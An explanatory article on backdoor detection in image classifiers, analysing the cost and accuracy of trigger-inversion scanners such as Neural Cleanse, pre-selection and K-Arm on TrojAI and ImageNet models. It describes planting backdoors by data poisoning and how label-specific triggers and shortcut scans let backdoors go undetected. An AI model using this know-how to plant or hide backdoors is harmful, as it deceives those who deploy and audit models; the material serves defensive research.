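# Searching for backdoor triggers across many labels and label pairs in image classifiers

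## Why the cost of a scan grows with the number of classes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as ten digits, 43 traffic signs or the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network. The network then gives a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, called the target label, when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On pictures without the trigger, the network performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor.

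Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They stamp the trigger onto some training images, change the labels of those images to the target label, and train the network on the mixture. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this to a traffic-sign classifier in *Neural Cleanse*, using a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label, was 97.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a version without the backdoor, a gap too small to make most people suspicious.

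A universal backdoor makes the model assign the target label to images of any class when they carry the trigger. A label-specific backdoor does this only for images of one class, which papers call the source class or victim class. For example, a backdoor is universal if a sticker makes the model classify any traffic sign as a speed limit sign, and label-specific if the sticker works only on stop signs.

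Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, aimed its backdoor programme at finished models. Someone checking a finished model has only a few clean images to work with. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes fewer than 20 per class. The person checking has no example of the trigger and does not know the target label.

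### Inverting the trigger for one target label

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and clean images. The scanner assumes one label is the target and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean images. Reese and colleagues call the method computationally intensive but arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

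The search needs a way of putting a candidate trigger onto an image that a computer can adjust a little at a time. The usual stamping formula is

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · P

where x is the clean image, x' is the stamped image, P is a pattern of colour values and M is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image completely, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. Values in between blend the two. Planted triggers often have hard edges and no blending at all, but the in-between values matter for the search, because they make it possible to compute how a slight change to the mask would change the model's answer.

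For a suspected target label t, the scanner then looks for the M and P that minimise

L(t, F(x')) + α · ‖M‖₁

over the clean images. F is the model and L is the cross-entropy loss, a number that falls as the model puts more probability on t. The term ‖M‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is just the sum of its values, and it roughly counts the pixels that the trigger replaces. This sum is the trigger size. The weight α sets how much the search cares about size compared with success.

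The size term lets the method distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. Without it, the optimizer could paint a whole stop sign over every image, and any decent classifier, clean or not, would label the result a stop sign. In a clean model, it generally takes a lot of pixels to push images of all the other classes over to t. In a backdoored model, training has created a shortcut, so the change needed to reach the target label is no larger than the attacker's trigger. For the white square on the traffic signs, which has a size of 16, Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger of size 14.71. A scanner can then flag a model when one label's trigger is much smaller than those of the other labels, or when it falls below a fixed threshold.

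If the weight α is too large, the resulting pattern is tiny but does not work. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust α during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as the target label. Shen and colleagues also require a 99% success rate before they accept a trigger.

The scan is slow because every optimization step sends a batch of stamped images through the whole network and the gradients back, and a run takes many steps. For an eight-layer face recognition network, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one GPU. The network had 1,283 labels, so the full scan took 5.2 hours. They put the figure for more complicated models at up to 17 days.

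### Counting the runs

The clean images a scanner uses depend on the type of backdoor. In a universal run for target label t, the scanner stamps images from all the other N − 1 classes and looks for one pattern that makes the classifier label them all as t. In a label-specific run, it stamps images from only one source class.

A universal run cannot replace the label-specific ones, even when it tests the right target label. If the planted trigger works only on stop signs, most of the images in the universal run do not respond to it. The optimizer then has to enlarge the mask until it pushes those images to the target label in some other way, so the final trigger may look as large as one found for a clean label. People who build backdoors can deliberately strengthen this effect. Reese and colleagues report that their test team put the trigger on images of other classes during training and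 kept the correct labels, so the model learned to react to the trigger only on the source class.

A model with N classes has N possible target labels, so scanning for universal backdoors takes N runs. A label-specific backdoor can have any of the N classes as its source and any of the remaining N − 1 as its target, so scanning for these takes N(N − 1) runs. The order of the pair matters, so stop sign to speed limit and speed limit to stop sign are separate runs. A scanner that covers both types of backdoor needs N + N(N − 1) = N² runs.

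| Classes (N) | Universal runs (N) | Label-specific runs (N(N − 1)) | Both (N²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (handwritten digits) | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 43 (German traffic signs) | 43 | 1,806 | 1,849 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Shen and colleagues measured an exhaustive per-label scan on ImageNet models. It took 221,000 seconds per model on a single GPU, which is about 61 hours, or 221 seconds per label. If each source-target pair also took 221 seconds, scanning the 999,000 pairs in the last row would take about 221 million seconds, or about seven years, for one model on one GPU.

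The seven-year figure is calculated rather than measured, and its assumption that every run takes the same time may not hold. A label-specific run processes images from only one class, so it may well be faster than a universal run. But for the whole scan to fit into the same 61 hours, each pair would have to take about a thousandth of the time a label takes. The runs are independent, so adding GPUs would shorten the scan in proportion to their number, but 100 GPUs would still take 26 days to scan that one model.

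Shen and colleagues tried to scan every label pair on ImageNet models with label-specific backdoors. They report more than a million seconds, or two weeks, per model, but they also say the scan could not finish, so two weeks is best read as a lower bound. At 221 seconds a run, two weeks would cover about 5,500 pairs, roughly half a percent of the total.

Exhaustive scans become slow well below 1,000 classes. The same researchers found that a scan of a model with 23 classes did not finish within 15 hours. If the full scan consisted of 529 runs, each would take more than 100 seconds on average.

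### Where a scanner can save time, and what it can lose

Shen and colleagues modelled their scanner, K-Arm, on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about dividing a limited number of tries among many options. They therefore call each candidate for inversion an arm, whether it is a target label or a source-target pair. The total computation for a scan is the number of arms, times the optimization steps per arm, times the computation per step. A scanner can save computation by reducing any of these three.

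Pre-screening can reduce the number of arms before any optimization by using the model's scores on clean images to discard arms that look unlikely. If a filter kept 1% of the ImageNet pairs (an invented figure, like the other percentages here), the remaining 9,990 runs would take about 26 days at 221 seconds each.

Another option is pre-selection, introduced by Neural Cleanse, which optimizes every arm briefly and then finishes only those with the smallest triggers. This saves a lot of time, but every arm still needs a brief run. If each brief run took 2% as long as a full run, the brief runs for 999,000 arms would take 51 days.

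Finally, a scanner can keep the same list of arms and make each run faster, for example by simplifying what it optimizes. If each run took a tenth of the time, the scan would take a little over eight months instead of seven years. The number of runs would still grow with the square of N, so this approach is more useful on a model with few classes or in combination with one of the others.

These shortcuts can lose the true arm, the one that leads to the planted trigger, because they judge an arm before a full run has shown what its trigger looks like. Shen and colleagues show this in a model with 14 labels and a universal backdoor, where pre-selection kept the five labels with the smallest triggers after ten steps. It dropped the true target label, whose trigger was still much larger than those of most clean labels. Shorter runs carry a similar risk, because a run that ends too soon can leave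 the true trigger looking as big as an ordinary one. In either case, the scanner reports a clean model, and nothing in its output shows that it skipped the true arm.

An exhaustive scan is not always more accurate than a shortcut, because each additional label or pair it checks is another chance to raise a false alarm as well as to find the backdoor. Some small patterns redirect images although nobody planted them. A dog's nose on pictures of cats, for example, may be enough to make a classifier label them "dog". Inversion will find such natural features if it runs long enough on enough pairs, and Shen and colleagues blame them for many of the false alarms that exhaustive scanners raised in their experiments.

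Clean models are especially hard to scan quickly. On a backdoored model, a scanner with a fixed size threshold can stop as soon as one arm yields a small enough trigger. If it tries the arms in random order, this happens about halfway through the list on average. A clean model has no true arm to find, so the scanner must either try every arm or stop at a set budget and declare the model clean on incomplete evidence. Someone who screens models from mostly honest suppliers will face this slow case nearly every time. Because clean models take longer, the average scanning time over a test set depends on how many of its models are clean.

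### The TrojAI competition

Several of the scanners that try to reduce the computation competed on the test bed of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts its public leaderboard. Participants submit software, and a server runs it on hidden test models, about half of which contain a backdoor. The first four rounds dealt with image classifiers, which the organisers had trained on images of synthetic traffic signs in front of road scenes.

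| Round | Test models | Classes per model | Clean images per class | Backdoors | Time limit | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 100 | Universal | 24 hours | 864 |
| 2 | 144 | 5 to 25 | 10 or 20 | Universal and label-specific | 24 hours | 600 |
| 3 | 288 | 5 to 25 | 10 or 20 | As in round 2, in models with adversarial training | 48 hours | 600 |
| 4 | 288 | 15 to 44 | 2 to 5 | Label-specific only, sometimes several, with extra conditions | 48 hours | 600 |

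The time limits come from Shen and colleagues, and the last column is simple division. Their limit for round 3 differs from the one in *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), which announced 36 hours for the 288 models, or 450 seconds each. The organisers may have extended the limit later.

In round 1, the triggers were single-colour polygons on the surface of the sign. There were five classes and all the backdoors were universal, so a scanner needed only five runs, one per class. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, a software bug left two of the test models without a trigger even though they were labelled as poisoned, so a perfect detector would have appeared to miss both.

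Round 2 introduced label-specific backdoors, and with them the quadratic count of label pairs. It also added a second kind of trigger, an Instagram-style filter that changes the colours of the whole image. Filters fit the stamping formula above badly because inversion looks for a small mask, and a filter changes every pixel. Reese and colleagues point out that filters challenge the assumption, which many detection methods rely on, that the trigger is compact.

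For round 3 the organisers kept the design of round 2 and added adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately misleading images so that it learns to resist them. Kulp-McDowall mentions concerns over false positives in the round 2 data as one reason for moving to round 3. If small perturbations can easily fool a model, inversion will also find small triggers in it, even if it has no backdoor, and this can cause false positives. Planted triggers should be easier to distinguish in more robust models.

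Round 4 allowed several triggers in one model and attached conditions to them (TrojAI, 2020, *Round4 Is Now Live*). Besides being on the right source class, a trigger might have to be in a certain part of the image or have a certain colour to work.

As the number of classes grew, the time limits left less time for each run of an exhaustive search. In round 1, the limit allowed 173 seconds for each of the five universal runs on a five-class model. A 25-class model in round 2 has 625 possible runs, so the 600-second limit allowed slightly less than one second per run. With 44 classes in round 4, there are 1,892 source-target pairs, and each gets about a third of a second. Shen and colleagues measured how long the exhaustive scan took on the training models that the organisers released for these rounds. It averaged 624 seconds per model in round 1 and more than 30,000 seconds in each of the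 other three rounds, at least 50 times the limit.

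## Neural Cleanse: scanning every label, then only a shortlist

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is the usual baseline for later scanners. It runs trigger inversion once for each of the N labels, then compares the sizes of the resulting triggers to see whether one is suspiciously small. For models with very many labels, it also has a pre-selection mode that takes less compute because it finishes only a shortlist of the runs.

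Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves: one for digits, one for traffic signs, and two for faces, one covering 65 people and the other 1,283. The other two came from a different team, which had planted backdoors in a face recognition network with 2,622 labels by retuning selected neurons.

The large face models are the reason for the faster mode. The 1,283-label network, which took 5.2 hours to scan, is small and takes images of 55 by 47 pixels. The 2,622-label networks have 16 layers and take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their full scan takes up to 17 days, or about 560 seconds per label, compared with 14.6 for the smaller network. Having twice as many labels only doubles the scan time, and the rest of the increase comes from slower runs.

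### The outlier test

After the last run, the scanner has N trigger sizes. It takes their median and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here s is the label's trigger size. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

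Suppose a model has seven labels with trigger sizes of 15, 52, 55, 60, 66, 70 and 80 (invented numbers). The median is 60, and the distances from it are 45, 8, 5, 0, 6, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 8. The test flags the first label because its index is 45 / 11.9, or 3.8, while the second label's index is only 0.7.

In the experiments, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model stayed below 2. But in the backdoored 1,283-label network, the full scan flagged 23 clean labels along with the backdoor's target label. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 of 1,283, would fall far enough below the median by chance to exceed the cutoff of 2. A fixed cutoff should therefore flag more clean labels as N grows. Chance may not fully explain the 23 labels, since the clean version of the same network had no label above the cutoff. Wang and colleagues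 think these labels are easier to reach than the others.

A larger label set also makes larger planted triggers detectable. A universal trigger for a clean label has to redirect images from more classes to that label, so it needs more pixels, and a planted trigger can be larger before the two are hard to tell apart by size. The test caught triggers covering 39% of the image on the 1,283-label network, but only up to 18% on the digit network.

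The outlier test relies on most labels being clean. When the researchers planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 traffic signs, the test had great difficulty finding them. Inversion still recovered each trigger correctly, but too many triggers were small for any of them to be an outlier.

### When a single run stops

Wang and colleagues say only that they optimize until convergence, but the system's published code contains the exact rule (Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*). The weight α on trigger size starts at zero, so the search first looks for a pattern of any size that works. After ten steps in a row with 99% success, the code sets α to a preset positive value. It then multiplies α by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.8 after ten unsuccessful ones.

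The run can stop early once it has found a trigger with 99% success and the best trigger has shrunk by less than 1% at each of the last 20 steps. It must also have both raised and lowered α. Lowering α means the search has shrunk the mask until the trigger stopped working, so there is probably little left to remove. With the default settings, even the quickest run needs about 30 steps.

This rule saves steps on triggers that have settled, but every label still has to reach that point.

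### Pre-selection step by step

Pre-selection relies on an observation about how runs develop. The search finds an approximate trigger in the first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time fine-tuning it. An early ranking of the labels might therefore already have the true target near the top. On the 1,283-label network, the procedure was as follows:

1. Optimize a trigger for every label, one iteration at a time.
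2. After each iteration, rank the labels by trigger size and list the 100 smallest.
3. Compare the list with the previous one. Stop when successive lists have shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations in a row.
4. Complete the full optimization for the 100 labels on the list.
5. Do the same for another 100 labels picked at random, to learn what ordinary trigger sizes look like.
6. Apply the outlier test.

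The brief runs took 35 minutes, or 1.6 seconds per label, about a ninth as long as a full run. The 200 full runs took another 44 minutes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2, or 75% less time. It found the true target label, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 in the full scan.

The drop in falsely flagged labels from 23 to nine may reflect an unreliable early ranking rather than an improvement. The target's index hardly changed, so the median and the MAD were probably about the same in both scans, and the same labels should have crossed the cutoff. If so, the early ranking left out most of the 14 missing labels even though their triggers would have ended up among the smallest in the model. Randomness in the runs could also explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only one backdoored network. For the 2,622-label models, Wang and colleagues used only pre-selection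 and had no full scan to compare it with.

Anyone who reimplements the procedure has to change the starting value of α. Wang notes in a code comment that it should not be zero for early detection. If it were, the first ten steps would not penalize trigger size, and a ranking after ten steps would compare masks that had been optimized without regard to size.

### Why a shortlist and an outlier test fit poorly together

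The outlier test requires an estimate of how large an ordinary trigger is in the model being tested, but pre-selection drops most of the labels that could provide it. The shortlisted labels are a biased sample because they were chosen for their small triggers.

Suppose the smallest of the seven invented sizes were 40 instead of 15, as it might be in a clean model. Over all seven labels its index is 1.7, and the model passes. If the scanner finishes only the three labels with the smallest triggers, the sizes are 40, 52 and 55. The median is then 52 and the MAD is 3, so the index of the smallest rises to 2.7 and the test reports a backdoor in a clean model. The test can also miss a real backdoor if several clean labels on the shortlist have small triggers, because they pull the median down towards the size of the planted trigger.

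The sizes from the brief runs cannot replace the missing sizes, because triggers from those runs are unfinished and therefore too large. Nearly every finished trigger would look small in comparison. A fixed size threshold for each class would avoid the problem, but setting it requires knowing in advance what size is suspicious.

Wang and colleagues dealt with this by running the 100 random labels, which took about 22 of the scan's 79 minutes. That added time is acceptable for a model with many labels. With only 14 labels, however, full runs on five shortlisted labels and five random ones would leave just four labels without a full run. If a brief run again took a ninth as long as a full one, the whole scan would take about 17% less time than an exhaustive scan.

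The random sample can also recover a target label that pre-selection dropped, but this is unlikely on the models where pre-selection saves the most time. With 1,283 labels and 100 on the shortlist, a random 100 of the remaining 1,183 would include a dropped target about 8% of the time.

### Backdoors that work on only one source class

The standard scan assumes a universal backdoor. For label-specific backdoors, Wang and colleagues propose scanning every source-target pair and applying the same outlier test to all the trigger sizes. They tested this on the digit classifier, planting a backdoor in one of its 90 pairs. They report that it worked, but give no times or trigger sizes. Ten digits are also an easier case than hundreds of classes, many of which are so similar that a small change can move an image from one to another.

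Even with pre-selection, this scan is impractical for large label sets. The 1,283-label network has about 1.64 million pairs. If a brief run took 1.6 seconds for a pair, as it does for a label, the brief runs alone would take 31 days.

Neural Cleanse also suggests that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor of N to log N. For 1,000 classes, that would mean roughly 10,000 runs instead of 999,000. The paper leaves the algorithm to future work without describing it. Presumably it would test groups of source classes together and split any group that looked suspicious. But a large group with one affected class behaves much like a universal run, so it may never look suspicious enough to split.

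### The re-test by the K-Arm group

Shen and colleagues ran the most extensive test of pre-selection. They used Neural Cleanse in both modes as baselines for their own scanner, K-Arm, so they had an interest in the outcome. They took some care to make the comparison fair, using the same GPU, batch size and stopping condition for each run.

The brief runs lasted ten epochs per label, or longer if the first working trigger took more time to appear. The search then ran to completion on three of the five labels in round 1 of TrojAI, on the 20% of labels or pairs with the smallest triggers in rounds 2 to 4, and on the 100 with the smallest triggers on ImageNet.

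| Models | Full scan, accuracy | Full scan, seconds per model | Pre-selection, accuracy | Pre-selection, seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 1 | 72% | 624 | 71% | 508 |
| TrojAI round 2 | none given | over 30,000 | 51% | 3,708 |
| TrojAI round 3 | none given | over 30,000 | 58% | 3,483 |
| TrojAI round 4 | none given | over 30,000 | 55% | 3,210 |
| ImageNet, universal | 71% | 221,000 | 64% | 43,000 |
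| ImageNet, label-specific | none given | over 1,000,000 | 54% | 171,000 |

In round 1, finishing the scan for only three of the five labels cut the time by less than a fifth and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In the later rounds, pre-selection was at least eight times faster than the full scan, but it still took more than five times the competition's 600-second limit.

Pre-selection's accuracy averaged 58% over the four rounds, which a program that called every model clean would have matched or slightly beaten. The re-test included all the clean models but left out those with filter backdoors, because some of the baselines could not handle them. Roughly half of the original 4,000 or so models were clean, so about 60% of the 3,231 models in the re-test must have been. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models, supports the same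 conclusion. It is the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Pre-selection scored 0.72 in round 1 and then 0.54, 0.61 and 0.55.

The ImageNet figures come from few models. The universal set had seven backdoored and seven clean models, so 71% is ten correct out of 14 and 64% is nine. Pre-selection therefore classified one fewer model correctly and cut the scan time to a fifth. The label-specific set had six backdoored and seven clean models, so 54% is seven correct out of 13, which is the same accuracy as calling every model clean.

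Shen and colleagues may also have tested a weaker version of pre-selection than the original. A full run on these ImageNet models took an average of 221 seconds. Full runs on 100 random labels as well as the 100 on the shortlist would have taken about 44,000 seconds, more than the 43,000 they report for the entire scan. Most likely they left out the random sample, which they do not mention in the main text of their paper. They also do not say there whether the baselines used the outlier test or a fixed threshold. If they used the outlier test, some of the errors may come from the biased shortlist described above.

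### How pre-selection lost the target in model #56

In model #56 from round 2, which has 14 labels, pre-selection dropped the target label after ten steps. The scanner could finish only five labels within the time limit, and all five were clean. The 20% rule from the main experiments would have kept only about three of the 14 labels and would also have dropped the target.

The early ranking fails here because trigger size after a few steps depends heavily on where the search starts. A clean label's trigger can quickly become fairly small and then stop shrinking, while the target label's trigger can start large and keep shrinking until it is far smaller than the rest. Model #56 is not unusual, since K-Arm's own short warm-up ranked the target label first in only 60 to 70% of sampled models.

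A longer shortlist would catch more of these targets but require more full runs. In model #56, the random sample from the original procedure would also have helped, because five labels drawn from the nine that pre-selection dropped would have included the target 56% of the time.

### Why the exhaustive scan also made mistakes

The full scan checks every label, yet it misclassified 28% of the round 1 models. The results table gives no accuracy for rounds 2 to 4, but Shen and colleagues mention 57% in the text, at 32,000 seconds per model. That accuracy is only about two points higher than pre-selection's over the same rounds.

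Shen and colleagues attribute the errors to natural features like the dog's nose, which turn up because Neural Cleanse keeps raising α on a clean label for as long as that label's trigger works. This seems plausible, but their results do not separate false alarms from missed backdoors, so it is hard to tell how much of the error it explains. Another possible cause in round 1 is that the median and MAD are unreliable with only five labels, so an outlier test based on them will make mistakes even if every inversion goes well.

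Success rates do not help distinguish backdoored labels from clean ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The recovered triggers worked on more than 99% of images for backdoored classes, and the rate for clean classes was within one percentage point of that. The rates are so close because Neural Cleanse adjusts α to keep the success rate high in every run, so the verdict depends entirely on trigger size.

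### An unexplained time in the re-test

The times for label-specific backdoors on ImageNet are inconsistent. If the two-week full scan by Shen and colleagues covered all 999,000 pairs, each pair took 1.2 seconds. But their run for one label took 221 seconds, and a Neural Cleanse run in an ImageNet example in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) took nine minutes. The full scan could not finish, so perhaps Shen and colleagues stopped it before scanning most of the pairs.

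That would not explain the pre-selection result, which does include an accuracy figure. Pre-selection has to optimize every pair briefly before ranking them. If the whole scan took 171,000 seconds, each of the million pairs would have had at most 0.17 seconds, hardly enough for ten epochs on a large network. The scan may have covered only some of the pairs, but this isn't stated in the main text. The 54% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how pre-selection performs on a million candidates.

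### Neural Cleanse as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new detectors with Neural Cleanse. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) both attribute its "substantial time overhead" to its need for the training data, though it does not strictly need that data. Wang and colleagues repeated their scans with half of the test images and again separated all the clean models from the backdoored ones. For some of their models, however, half of the test set is still thousands of images, far more than the handful per class in TrojAI.

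*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports times for three label sets, none of them large: 2.3 seconds on digits, 75 seconds on the 43 traffic signs and 250 seconds on PubFig, the data set used for Wang and colleagues' 65-person face model. The traffic signs have about four times as many classes as the digits but take 32 times as long, so here too the time each run takes matters more than the number of labels.

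Some recent experiments use more than 100 classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests Neural Cleanse and a modified version of it, among other detectors, and its data sets include a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) uses the full 1,000 classes but, to save time, scans only 100 labels. It always includes the true target among them, which requires knowing the target in advance.

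## K-Arm: scheduling the search as a bandit problem

Pre-selection ranks the arms once and permanently drops some of them. Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm to rank the arms again after every short stretch of optimization. If an arm's trigger starts out large, the scanner can set that arm aside and return to it when the other arms stop improving.

In the bandit problem behind this design, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown average payouts and has a limited number of pulls. The gambler can pull the machine that has paid best so far or try another, which may turn out to pay better or may waste a pull.

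*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the problem. In regret minimization, the gambler keeps the payouts, so every pull on a poor machine costs money. In best-arm identification, the pulls are only a test, and the gambler succeeds by naming the best machine at the end. A backdoor scan is closer to best-arm identification, because time spent on clean arms does no harm as long as the verdict is right and arrives within the time limit.

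### The scan, step by step

In K-Arm, one pull of an arm is one round of trigger optimization, and rounds vary in length. A round succeeds as soon as the optimizer finds a trigger that is smaller than the arm's previous one and works on at least 99% of the images. It fails if ten epochs (passes through the clean images) go by without such a trigger. The scan then runs as follows:

1. Give every arm two rounds as a warm-up and record its trigger sizes.
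2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.3, pick any of the K arms at random. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest score.
3. Run one round on that arm and update its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one arm has a small enough trigger or the time runs out.
5. Report a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed threshold, which is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models.

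The selection rule in step 2 is epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.3. The random picks ensure that any arm can still be selected, however bad its score. Measuring progress takes at least two warm-up rounds, since the first gives the trigger's starting size and the second shows whether it is shrinking.

K-Arm leaves most arms unfinished, so an outlier test would have too few finished triggers to compare, and K-Arm needs a fixed threshold instead. TrojAI images are 224 by 224 pixels, so a size of 300 is a square of about 17 by 17 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. If the mask has a separate value for each colour channel, as the paper's definition implies, the square is 10 by 10 pixels.

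Shen and colleagues tested thresholds on 40 models from round 2 of TrojAI, half of them backdoored. Thresholds between 300 and 500 gave a stable accuracy of about 91%, while lower ones missed many real triggers. Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers from the scope of their method, and a fixed threshold makes that exclusion strict. A cutoff of 300 would probably have missed the largest trigger that Wang and colleagues' outlier test caught on their 1,283-label network, which covered about 1,000 pixels.

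### Scoring an arm

The score should be high for the arm most likely to lead to the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues print it as

A(l) = (‖M(l)‖₁ − ‖M₁(l)‖₁) / tm(l) + β / ‖M(l)‖₁

where l is the arm, M(l) is its current mask and M₁(l) is the mask of its first working trigger. The time spent on the arm so far is tm(l), and β is a constant set to 100,000. The fraction with tm(l) is the shrinkage term, which measures how fast the trigger has changed in size. The part with β is the size term, which grows as the trigger gets smaller.

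Shen and colleagues explain that both a small trigger and a steady reduction in its size make an arm promising. Early in the scan, most triggers are large, so the term that rewards small triggers is low and the shrinkage term should determine the choice of arm. Later, shrinkage slows even for the true target, and the size term determines the choice instead.

The printed formula instead lowers the score when a trigger shrinks, because the current size is then smaller than the first one and the shrinkage term is negative. Swapping the two sizes fixes this. The invented example below compares the two versions for a target arm whose trigger starts large and a clean arm whose trigger starts small and stalls.

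| Arm | First size | Current size | Seconds spent | Score with the sizes swapped | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, early | 6,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 50 + 33 = 83 | −50 + 33 = −17 |
| Clean, early | 1,600 | 1,500 | 60 | 2 + 67 = 68 | −2 + 67 = 65 |
| Target, late | 6,000 | 500 | 300 | 18 + 200 = 218 | −18 + 200 = 182 |
| Clean, late | 1,600 | 1,400 | 300 | 1 + 71 = 72 | −1 + 71 = 71 |

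With the sizes swapped, the early score favours the target even though its trigger is twice as large. The printed version favours the clean arm and penalises the target for its fast progress. Both versions pick the target late in the scan, so the sign matters most early in the scan, when the target's trigger is larger. K-Arm is supposed to handle this situation better than pre-selection.

The sign error is probably only in the paper. In the test on 40 models, Shen and colleagues also varied β from 100 to 1,000,000 and found that accuracy hardly changed. At β = 100, a trigger of size 1,000 has a size term of just 0.1, so the choice of arm depends almost entirely on shrinkage. With the printed sign, the scheduler would have favored the arms that shrank least, and accuracy should have suffered. This evidence is indirect, since random picks can still find the right arm when there are few arms.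 Anyone who reimplements K-Arm should subtract the current trigger size from the first one, or check the formula against the released code.

Even with the sign corrected, the score can favor an arm that has stalled. The arm's shrinkage term falls toward zero because tm(l) keeps growing, but its size term stays the same. Suppose a clean arm gets stuck at a size of 400, just above the TrojAI threshold. Its size term stays at 250, three times the early target's whole score in the table. The scheduler would keep choosing the stuck arm, and the target would advance only through random picks, which with 20 arms reach it once in 67 rounds on average. Rounds on the stuck arm are also the longest, because failed rounds use all ten epochs.

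### The expected cost

The paper's appendix estimates how long K-Arm takes to finish the target's arm. Let t be the time for one round and R the total number of rounds the target needs. Let p be the probability that the target has the highest score when the scheduler picks by score.

The warm-up gives two rounds to each of K arms, which costs 2Kt. After that, the scheduler picks by score with probability 1 − ε and finds the target with probability p. It picks at random with probability ε and finds the target with probability 1/K. The target's share of the rounds is therefore

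(1 − ε)p + ε/K

An event that happens with probability q on each try takes 1/q tries on average. The target still needs R − 2 rounds after the warm-up, so the expected cost of the whole scan is

2Kt + (R − 2)t / ((1 − ε)p + ε/K)

Neural Cleanse scans the labels one at a time, running all R rounds on each before moving to the next. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so its average position is (K + 1)/2. If the scan stops once it has finished the target, it takes (K + 1)Rt/2 on average. With the outlier test, it has to finish every label, which takes KRt.

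The table uses ε = 0.3, an assumed p of 0.5 and R = 50, the appendix's example. All compute is in units of t.

| Arms (K) | K-Arm warm-up | K-Arm selection | K-Arm total | One by one, stopping at the target | One by one, all arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 117 | 127 | 150 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 137 | 2,137 | 25,025 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 137 | 2,000,137 | 25,000,025 | 50,000,000 |

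K-Arm takes only 15% less time than a scan that stops at the target when there are five arms, but it is almost 12 times faster when there are 1,000. The selection phase takes nearly the same time for a thousand arms as for a million, because it depends on K only through the small term ε/K. The warm-up grows in proportion to K, so it soon takes up almost all of the running time as K increases.

This limits how much scheduling can save. For very large K, K-Arm reduces the number of rounds from KR/2 to 2K, a factor of R/4, or 12.5 when R is 50. Against a scan of all arms, the factor is 25. These are constant factors, so the number of rounds for label pairs still grows quadratically with the number of labels. If a full run of 50 rounds takes 221 seconds, as it did for one ImageNet label, a round takes 4.4 seconds, and a warm-up of 2,000,000 rounds would take about 102 days on one GPU. For this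 reason, Shen and colleagues combine the scheduler with pre-screening, which discards most arms before the warm-up starts.

The appendix also includes a proof that K-Arm beats a one-by-one scan, but the proof does not cover large models. It assumes that the target gets more than 2/K of the rounds and that R is larger than 2K, which Shen and colleagues say is usually true. For 1,000 arms, R would have to exceed 2,000, and their own example has 50.

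The conclusion still holds there, because the proof uses a much lower share of the rounds than the target is likely to get. Substituting directly into the two formulas shows that, with 1,000 arms, K-Arm is ahead as long as the target gets more than about 0.21% of the rounds after the warm-up. With five arms, the target needs about 34%, so K-Arm depends more on good scores when there are few labels.

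In the 1,000-arm case, random picks alone would give the target 0.03% of the rounds. At that rate, finishing the target would take about 160,000 rounds, over six times as many as the one-by-one scan. Random picks can help only by advancing a neglected target far enough for its score to get it selected. They also slow down a scan that is already going well. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lengthens the selection phase from 107 to 192 rounds in the same example, consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that a large ε increases the running time.

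### How well the formula fits real scans

For universal backdoors on ImageNet, the K-Arm scheduler without pre-screening took 19,000 seconds per model, while the exhaustive scan took 221,000. That is 11.6 times faster, and the formula gives 11.7. The match is partly luck, because the formula does not describe clean models and half of the 14 models were clean. The choice of p matters little with this many arms, because selection accounts for only 137 of the 2,137 rounds.

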